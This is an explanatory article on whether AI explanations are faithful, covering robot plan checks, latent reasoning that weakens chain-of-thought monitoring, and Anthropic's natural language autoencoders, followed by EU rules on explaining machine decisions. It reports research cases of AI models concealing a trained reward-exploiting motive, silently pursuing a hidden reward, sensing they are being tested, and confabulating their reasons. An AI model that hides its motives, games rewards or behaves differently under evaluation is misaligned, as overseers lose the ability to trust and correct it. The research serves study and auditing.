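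Wu and colleagues tested SEAL in simulation, with 50 trials of each task. It succeeded 94 to 97 percent of the time on familiar tasks. When a task combined familiar actions in a new way, such as putting a different pair of objects in the basket, SEAL outperformed earlier methods by up to 15 percent. Its success rate stayed above 91 percent when the researchers reworded the instructions or described the objects differently. The rate fell to 45 percent with a new camera angle and background, which was still more than 17 percent better than the next best method.

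SEAL can't help if all ten candidates are bad, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudges close contact between the gripper and an object. The experiments used copies of the simulated world to predict each outcome. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital replica, and mistakes in either would make the check less reliable. With ten candidates, the method took about a third of a second. That is acceptable for a robot arm at a table, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost five metres in that time.

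Wu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the outcome matches the plan, not that the plan caused the action. But their method does give the text a causal role. If someone replaced "pick up the soup" with "pick up the butter", GPT-4o should reject the sequences that end with the soup in the gripper and accept one that ends with the butter. The robot would then pass the overwriting test, if one of the ten candidates fitted the new text. This applies to what the robot says it will do, not to the reasons it gives. A similar check on a car could confirm that it yielded as announced, but not that it yielded because of the cyclist.

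### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Words may also be a poor medium for controlling movement. A step such as "pick up the soup" covers many short bursts of motion and contains no joint angles, so it helps little in choosing the movement needed at a given instant. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) therefore replaces the words with vectors, which are lists of numbers. The model generates a small set of vectors before moving and uses them throughout the following movements, without converting them into text.

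During training, a second copy of the model has to predict the correct movements from the same vectors. Its weights are an average of the first copy's recent weights. This pushes the first copy to produce vectors that another network can use. The researchers also left out connections that would let individual stretches of movement bypass the vectors.

They compared the model with π0.5, an existing robot model, in simulated tasks. When they moved the objects to new places, average success rose from 26.8 percent with π0.5 to 39.3 percent with the new model. When they changed the goal, it rose from 24.8 to 37.1 percent. On two real robots, the new model's average success rate for parts of tasks was 40.4 and 26.3 percent higher.

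The vectors may be more likely causes of the movement than Alpamayo's sentence, because training makes them useful for predicting the movement. But the network that produces the movements also receives the images, so the vectors need not determine the whole decision. People also can't read the vectors. If the robot reached for the wrong cup, an engineer would find a list of numbers, whereas an embodied chain of thought would at least have named a cup.

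### Hard problems without written steps

Language models that can write out their reasoning now depend less on doing so than they did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The hardest problems earlier models could solve would take about six minutes.

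This matters for safety because developers often have one AI system read another's reasoning and actions to catch harmful behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected.

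The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers regard the ability to reason without written steps and the ability to control written reasoning as imperfect measures of how well a monitor would work, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

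The two institutions' findings affect how much anyone can infer from a written reason, although neither set concerns robots. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the steps must contribute something to the answer. Once it can, it may still use the steps it writes, but they might be a record of the computation or an account written alongside it, and a reader can't tell which from the words. This problem has existed in driving from the start, because a network can learn to produce a path without writing anything.

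## Natural language autoencoders: translating a language model's activations into text

A language model that solves a problem without writing out any steps still computes activations, but people can't read these directly. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method that produces a few short paragraphs of text for each activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls the method a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. If its text is accurate, engineers could find out what a model computed even when the model's written reasoning leaves it out.

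### Questions with known answers

Earlier methods trained a second model, the reader, to answer questions about an activation. For LatentQA, Alexander Pan and colleagues recorded activations from conversations in which an earlier instruction had set some property of the replies, such as mentioning quantum mechanics. The researchers knew the instruction, so they could train the reader on questions about that property and the correct answers. Adam Karvonen and colleagues added other training tasks, such as predicting the words around the activation, and called their reader an activation oracle. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that activation oracles have recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that appeared nowhere in the conversation. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) extends this work to a single reader for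 several different models.

Models that answer questions about activations can be trained only on cases where a researcher already knows the answer. The question can also skew their answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. On a request about getting past electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up reason involving memorable brand names.

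### From numbers to words and back

Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) requires no known answers, because each description is checked against the activation it describes. The method uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays fixed and supplies activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its input and writes a description of it. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the activation's numbers from the description alone.

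If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *AR*(*z*) the reconstructor's output, training minimises the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt numbers:

*L* = E‖*h* − *AR*(*z*)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where *h̄* is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If returning the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

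An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers first gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. After this first stage, the FVE was 0.3 to 0.4.

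In the second stage, training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor rebuild the activation more closely, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the same pairs of descriptions and activations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing style close to that of the first stage. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the paper. The descriptions also became more informative, but sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, the accuracy of answers based on the descriptions rose from 83 to 86 percent on one set of classification questions about the text.

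### A rabbit before the rhyme

Opus 4.6 completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The autoencoder's description of that activation mentioned a rabbit repeatedly, including as the likely ending. It also contained a quoted phrase about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt.

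To find out whether the rabbit affected the rhyme, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into numbers, and subtracting the original version from the edited one gave a direction Δ. They added this direction to the model's activation at the line break:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common rhymes became "mouse" and "house". The change worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

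This counterfactual test is fairly weak, because the edited description contains the word "mouse" and the added numbers may just make that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

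*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests a more modest reading of these results. The values added to the activation carry the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the altered state affects the choice of number, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. The rhyme experiment leaves a similar doubt. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

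### English messages, Russian answers

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user who mentioned vodka received a reply in Russian, but the word did not seem to be the trigger. The descriptions of the model's activations contained references to Russian at points before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

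They then counted how often each language was mentioned in the descriptions of five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the language of the answer appeared well before the answer began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to have settled on a native language for the user from very slight cues. The researchers suspected that it had learned this from faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated a foreign question into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

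In this case, the descriptions only needed to provide a hypothesis that researchers could check against the training data. An activation oracle might also have detected Russian, but only if someone had thought to ask about it. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would directly test whether they caused the switches.

### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help uncover a motive that a model conceals. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training texts described an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to this study, reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught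 the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the trial, search the training texts or use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks an activation down into a few entries from a learned dictionary). The researchers trained the NLA and the sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented study. To succeed, the auditor had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

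Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors without access to the training texts won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions labelled this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder detected individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

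A success rate of 12 percent is low for a single audit, but audits can be repeated. If the attempts were independent, ten would give a 72 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.88¹⁰), although somebody would still have to recognise which report was right. The NLA helped auditors who could search all the training texts. It gave no benefit to those who could search only the texts from the first stage of training, who did well by searching for "reward model".

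Two features of the experiment probably made it easier than a real audit. The researchers read activations from a layer where an earlier study had found signs of the hidden motive, and descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. A company auditing a new model has no such study. The researchers also extended the grading rules of an earlier experiment to give credit for evidence from inside the model, so an auditor could win by citing an NLA description that was correct about the motive, without confirming it independently.

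### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude reads that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers see whether it blackmails the engineer. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so without saying that it suspected a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

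To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each response and had a language model look for signs of suspicion in the 50 descriptions. One suspicious description was enough to count the whole response. Anthropic reports the following rates:

| Source of the responses | Share with signs of suspicion in the descriptions |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
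| A test of whether Claude deletes files or does similar damage while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | Less than 1% |

In the file-deletion test, Claude never voiced suspicion. The low rate in ordinary use matters because the counting rule multiplies false alarms. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, about 5 percent of responses would count as suspicious.

Researchers can't directly check whether the model believed it was being tested, so they changed conditions that should affect that belief. Adding numbers associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the measured suspicion, and subtracting them lowered it. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more natural. Measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

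These results show that the descriptions respond to something that differs between tests and ordinary use. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, this could be the artificial style of the prompts or the layout of a benchmark. The grading counted a description of "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" as a sign of suspicion, but a model may recognise the format of a well-known exam without concluding that somebody is testing it. The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test it was lower than the suspicion the model openly expressed, and even descriptions taken right beside the words expressing suspicion didn't mention it.

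The researchers sampled 50 positions partly because NLAs take a lot of computation to run. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so covering a 10,000-token response would take about five million. Training also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Asking the model about its own state

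Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested would take much less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue against relying on its answer because the question may prompt the model to infer something it hadn't considered when it gave its original response, and because a deceptive model could lie. The verbalizer has less material for new inferences because it receives only one activation, and its training does not reward it for protecting the target model.

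Models have some ability to report their own activations. In 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic recorded the numbers that correspond to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. When asked whether it noticed an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes answered that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. This worked about 20 percent of the time with the best settings.

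In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. If the researchers had also added the concept of bread to its earlier activations, it more often said it had meant to write the word and made up a reason. The model's answer evidently depended on those activations and not on the text alone, but its claim of intent was still false, because it had not chosen the word.

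A model may also be unable to report much of what it computes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares models with people, who adjust their posture without noticing but can describe a plan to go shopping. The underlying research uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation inclines the model to say. According to the summary in *Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026), swapping two languages in what the lens reads changes which language the model reports for a passage, but not how it continues the passage.

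### What a good reconstruction proves

Many of an NLA's specific claims are false. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* that, for Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28 percent for names and 24 percent for details. For example, a text about Korean royal records led to a description that cited a specific chronicle the text didn't mention. Claims that recur at neighbouring positions are more often true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and check them by other methods.

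In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the NLAs' claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. This figure may overstate the confabulation, because a correct description of what a model is about to write, like the rabbit, may have no support in the text so far. But many of the claims are clearly wrong. For example, when the source gave a man's stage name and real name, one NLA invented three other names for him.

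Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues later trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and badly written sentences increased as reconstruction improved. The descriptions also became more useful, because a reader could answer more questions about the source from them.

This can happen because the reconstructor needs only enough information to pick out the right activation. Zhang and Turner tested how much of the text must be true for that. They trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in the usual way, and another using false statements written by Claude in the first stage of training.

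| First-stage descriptions | Final FVE | Claims true of the text after the first stage | Claims true of the text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99 percent of its claims were false. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude had usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and this may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. False statements can also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor learns to use. Training did remove material that didn't help reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every first-stage description, the sentence disappeared early in the second stage.

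The training goal doesn't require readable text either. In early experiments without the first stage, some of Anthropic's verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their FVE rose. The finished Claude NLAs don't seem to rely on a hidden code, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. But Denamganaï proves that a reconstruction score can't rule out such a code. If a verbalizer swapped the words "penalty" and "reward", and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the descriptions would mislead readers without changing any score.

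A true and informative statement can earn no reward. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is an arrow of length 1 that points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the reconstructor must output a single arrow of length 1. If it outputs the right-pointing arrow, its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. Without a description, the same output has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the verbalizer gains nothing by writing "horizontal".

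To reward such statements, Lek and colleagues give the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description and have it remove the blur. In the example, a blurred arrow might point somewhere between up and right, and "horizontal" would then show that it points right. In their tests on three models, this method kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in confabulation. The researchers acknowledge that it still rewards descriptions for predicting numbers rather than for being true.

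### Can a reader tell true from false?

Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions can be used to detect a false account of a conversation. For each of nearly 100 conversations with two open models, a program wrote short true statements and up to eight altered versions of each, with one or two facts changed. A language model then had to pick the true statement using only the NLA's description. A score of 0 means the description helped no more than one from another conversation, and 100 percent means every choice was correct. The score was 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. The same judge scored at least 92 percent when it could read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which of several conversations an activation came from, which is close to what the NLA is trained to do.

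A second experiment tested whether NLA descriptions could reveal something that the conversation alone doesn't show, namely whether a hint had changed the model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï also ran each question without the hint to establish whether it had changed the answer. A simple weighted sum of the activation's numbers could often detect this. Given one answer that the hint had changed and one that it hadn't, the sum ranked them correctly 72 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Yet none of the more than 1,000 NLA descriptions mentioned a hint. They all came from a single position, just before the answer, so descriptions from other positions might have mentioned it. An activation oracle did no better, though it was given only a general request to describe the text,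 which isn't the kind of request it was trained on.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies a similar standard to ordinary behaviour. It changes part of a prompt, such as the names of some parameters, and asks an AI agent to predict how the model will respond. NLAs, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve the predictions, although each had helped in earlier audits of specially trained models. An implanted motive may be easier to find because it is a single idea that affects many answers, whereas an everyday answer can depend on a small detail. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that rebuilding activations more accurately doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

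For now, the evidence supports using NLAs to suggest what to investigate, as in the Russian case, but not treating a single description as a faithful explanation, even if the reconstruction is excellent.

### Robot models

No published study appears to have applied an NLA or an activation oracle to a robot model, but researchers have used simpler tools. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) matched internal numbers of two robot models to words, found directions for meanings such as speed, and used them to change how a physical arm moved. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) fits simple formulas to a robot model's activations. These formulas produce values for features chosen in advance, not sentences.

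Palnitkar and Kurdydyk came closest to reading a robot model's activations as language when they applied the J-lens to G0.5. This model writes a plan, such as reaching for a door handle with the right gripper, and then produces the movement with the same network. They swapped "left" and "right" in the activations the lens reads. This changed the side in 88 percent of the plans that named one. The other arm did not reach instead in any of 35 cases, though some reaches stopped altogether. Changing the hand named in the instruction redirected 29 percent of the reaches.

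The plan's words depended mainly on layers that draw on earlier text and images, while the movement depended mainly on layers that carry a running memory forward. When the researchers forced the plan to name the other arm, the robot reached with that arm in 9 percent of cases. This rose to 60 percent when they also copied in the memory from a run with the opposite instruction.

The study covered only one model and calculated the movements without running them on a robot. Still, its result suggests that an NLA's description of one activation in such a machine could correctly predict that the robot will write "left gripper" but leave out the memory that is about to make it move the right one.

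## European rules on explaining machine decisions

The tests of faithfulness described so far require access to the machine, but someone whose application a computer has rejected usually has only the refusal letter. European Union law gives that person a right to an explanation. From January 2027, another EU law will require some machines to tell the people who work with them what they are about to do and why.

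### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract for €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit rating company, that she could not afford it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has consented to. In those cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

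One company had calculated the score and another had refused the contract, so it was unclear which had made the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the Court of Justice of the European Union settled this question in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court ruled that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

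CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its logic. The company had told her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected the rest. In October 2019 the court ruled against it, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the company had already explained enough. CK challenged that decision in a second Viennese court, which had to determine exactly what the company had to tell her.

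That court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, yet she had been refused the contract after an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. The explanation apparently described a different calculation from the one used for the refusal.

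### "Actually applied"

The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what makes information "meaningful", and whether the recipient must be able to verify that the decision was based on that information. On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) that a company must explain concisely and clearly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result.

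The judges reached this conclusion partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English word "logic" corresponds to a word for "procedure" in the Czech version and "principles" in the Polish one. "Meaningful" corresponds to "useful" in Dutch and "relevant" in Romanian. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to satisfy all of them.

The ruling requires an explanation, because a narration such as "we received your application, calculated a score and passed it on" would not give the principles. The word "actually" means that the explanation must also be faithful, so a rationale like those of the Frogger network would not be enough, however convincing CK found it. The Court applied this standard to the mismatch between the two results. If the Viennese court confirms the mismatch, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it produced the assessment sent to the operator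 and why that assessment differed from the result CK received.

### Why a formula isn't enough

According to the Court of Justice, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A formula can also be incomplete. A made-up scoring program might give age, address and household size a value from 0 to 100 each and average them:

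score = (age value + address value + household value) / 3

The operator accepts anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant with values of 70, 30 and 65 scores 55, so the operator turns her down. Most people could follow the formula, but it doesn't show her that the program gives her street a value of only 30. That number is in a separate table, much as the rectangle that stopped the corridor robot was in a settings file.

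The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how much different data would have changed the result. In the example, the company could tell the applicant that she would have reached 60 if her address had been worth 45. This is a counterfactual test used as an explanation, as in Johnson's Debrief. It also works for a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret. The Court held that complexity doesn't release a company from its duty to explain, and this method makes that duty more practical to meet.

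A counterfactual can be true and still explain the decision poorly. The applicant would also have reached 60 with an age value of 85. A company that wants to hide that it scores people by their street could mention only her age. The ruling does not specify which changes a company has to report, but it does require that people can understand which of their data the program used.

CK can't rerun the program herself, so she has to trust the company's answer. The expert's list of other people's scores would have helped CK check it, but the Court did not require companies to provide such a list. People have a right to verify that the personal data behind a decision are correct. CK could therefore find out that the company had her old address, but she still wouldn't know whether the address had lowered her score.

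### Who may see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if this would reveal a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, because authorities must weigh the competing interests case by case and a country can't fix the result in advance. A company that claims secrecy now has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides whether the person may see all or part of it. Companies must follow the same procedure when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

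This procedure allows an independent check. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. The authorities could enter CK's data into the scoring program, compare the result with the one the operator received, and change one value at a time. The ruling gives them access to the evidence but doesn't require them to run such a test, which would take technical staff and time.

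The Court of Justice interprets EU law, and the national court decides the dispute (Court press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The Court's interpretation binds other national courts that face a similar question.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 22 covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. If a bank employee reads a score and then rejects the application, the bank may be able to argue that a person decided. *Article 86* of the EU's 2024 AI Act partly covers such cases. It gives anyone affected by a decision a right to an explanation if an organisation based the decision on the output of certain AI systems, even if a person made the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

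The right covers "high-risk" systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, migration and policing. It does not cover AI used to run critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, although that is also on the list. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for fully automated decisions.

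People have this right against the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In a case like CK's, that would be the phone operator, whereas her GDPR claim was against the company that calculated the score. An operator knows how its staff used the score but may not know why it was low.

Article 86 of the AI Act requires the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer can explain the system's role by describing the steps, for example that a program scored the application and an employee read the score and decided. Explaining the main elements requires reasons, but "your credit score was too low" might be enough, even though it doesn't explain the score. Article 86 also has no equivalent of "actually applied". Courts may read "meaningful" as they do in the GDPR, but the wording of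 Article 86 requires clarity more explicitly than faithfulness.

The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the EU adopted an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026), which postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas. Article 86 is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so the right has formally existed since August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. The most natural reading is that nobody can use the right before December 2027, because no system legally counts as high-risk until then, though a court could read the dates differently.

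Even then, the right may not cover many systems already in use. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that older systems generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after the new date. The amendment applies this exemption to the whole Act, which would include Article 86. A bank that introduces a scoring program in 2027 and leaves it unchanged might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under that article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

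An applicant cannot check a deployer's explanation. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority, which oversees products on sale. Automatic logs would provide better evidence about a single decision, but the requirement to build them into high-risk systems has been postponed.

### Machines that announce what they will do and why

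These two laws cover certain kinds of decisions about people, which don't include a robot stopping in a corridor. The closest rule for robots is in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, though some websites still give 14 January, the date before the text was corrected.

Annex III of the regulation covers machines "with intended fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must design such a machine so that operators receive understandable information about the actions it has planned, including "what it is going to do and why". The machine must also respond to people appropriately, for instance through words, gestures or movement.

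"What it is going to do" calls for a description of the plan, and "why" calls for an explanation. The standard is that operators understand it. The requirement is listed under ergonomics, alongside items on work posture and pace, as a way to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It does not say that the stated reason has to be the real one. The hallway robot that composed its remarks from camera captions might well meet this standard, since most participants said its explanations had helped them. An announcement that put somebody in danger would probably breach the regulation's general duty to design machines safely, but a false reason for a harmless turn would not.

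The duty applies only where there is a corresponding hazard, and if the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet the objective, it need only come as close as possible. The regulation doesn't cover cars, so it doesn't apply to CW-Net or Alpamayo. It also excludes many household appliances, as well as research machines built for temporary use in laboratories. A commercial delivery robot is probably covered as a machine, but one that stops according to a fixed rectangle and the number 4 has no self-evolving logic. The wording is less clear on whether a neural network counts if its weights no longer change after the sale.

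The rule covers only planned actions, but some of the most important questions arise after something has gone wrong. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe an imaginary forklift with AI-controlled emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, but the system doesn't recognise a person and the brake never engages. Neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Announcing planned actions wouldn't help, because the truck had no plan to brake.

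### Records that the driver can't ask for

The Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to be able to record data on how their safety software makes decisions, and those data must remain available for a year. For machines in general, a log of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. If the forklift counts as self-evolving, there should be some record of why the brake didn't engage.

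But both records are kept "exclusively" to prove that the machine complies with the regulation, when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This rule gives the driver in Ståhl and Romani's example no right to them. The records are also kept for different periods, which could cause trouble. Eighteen months after an accident, an authority could still establish which version of the software had been running, but the data the software had acted on might be gone.

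Outside experts must check some machines before they go on sale. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that require this third-party assessment, including safety components that use machine learning. The assessment covers safety functions such as a forklift's braking. It would often not cover a separate program that words a robot's announcements, and in those cases the manufacturer would judge whether the announcements were good enough.

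Industry groups asked for more time to meet part of these duties. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that the five-year log requirement is unclear and that technical standards for it will come too late. The version of the regulation in force at the end of May 2026 still included this requirement and the January date.

The Digital Omnibus changed the rules for AI safety systems in machinery, which were due to come directly under the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on logging and human oversight. The European Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that this reorganises duties rather than removing them, but that the effect will depend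 on what the Commission writes. The new requirements could give operators better information or access to records, but the Omnibus doesn't specify either.

### Six levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, goes into much more detail about what a robot should tell people. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, led the work on it, and Wortham and Theodorou from the R5 project also took part.

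The standard treats transparency as information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a behaviour and meaningful to the person who receives it. This combines faithfulness with intelligibility. Because people need different information, the standard has separate scales for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. In outline, the scale for users looks like this, with examples for the robot in the corridor:

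| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written information on how the robot behaves | A manual that describes when it stops |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulation in which the user parks a trolley in its way |
| 3 | A short explanation, on request, of what it has just done | "I stopped because something stood within 40 centimetres of my front" |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in a given situation | "If the corridor were blocked, I would wait" |
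| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user | Spoken comments that become shorter as the user gains experience |

A robot can be at level 4 for users and level 1 for accident investigators. The standard doesn't prescribe a level for any particular robot. A buyer can require a particular level in a contract, or an assessor can test which level a finished robot reaches.

The levels are ordered by how much the robot offers its user, not by how reliable the information is. CoBot's accounts of its route are only narrations, and Hayes and Shah's system, which answers "What do you do when ...?", comes close to level 4. R5's muttering resembles level 5, except that it does not adapt to the listener, yet many listeners still misunderstood the robot.

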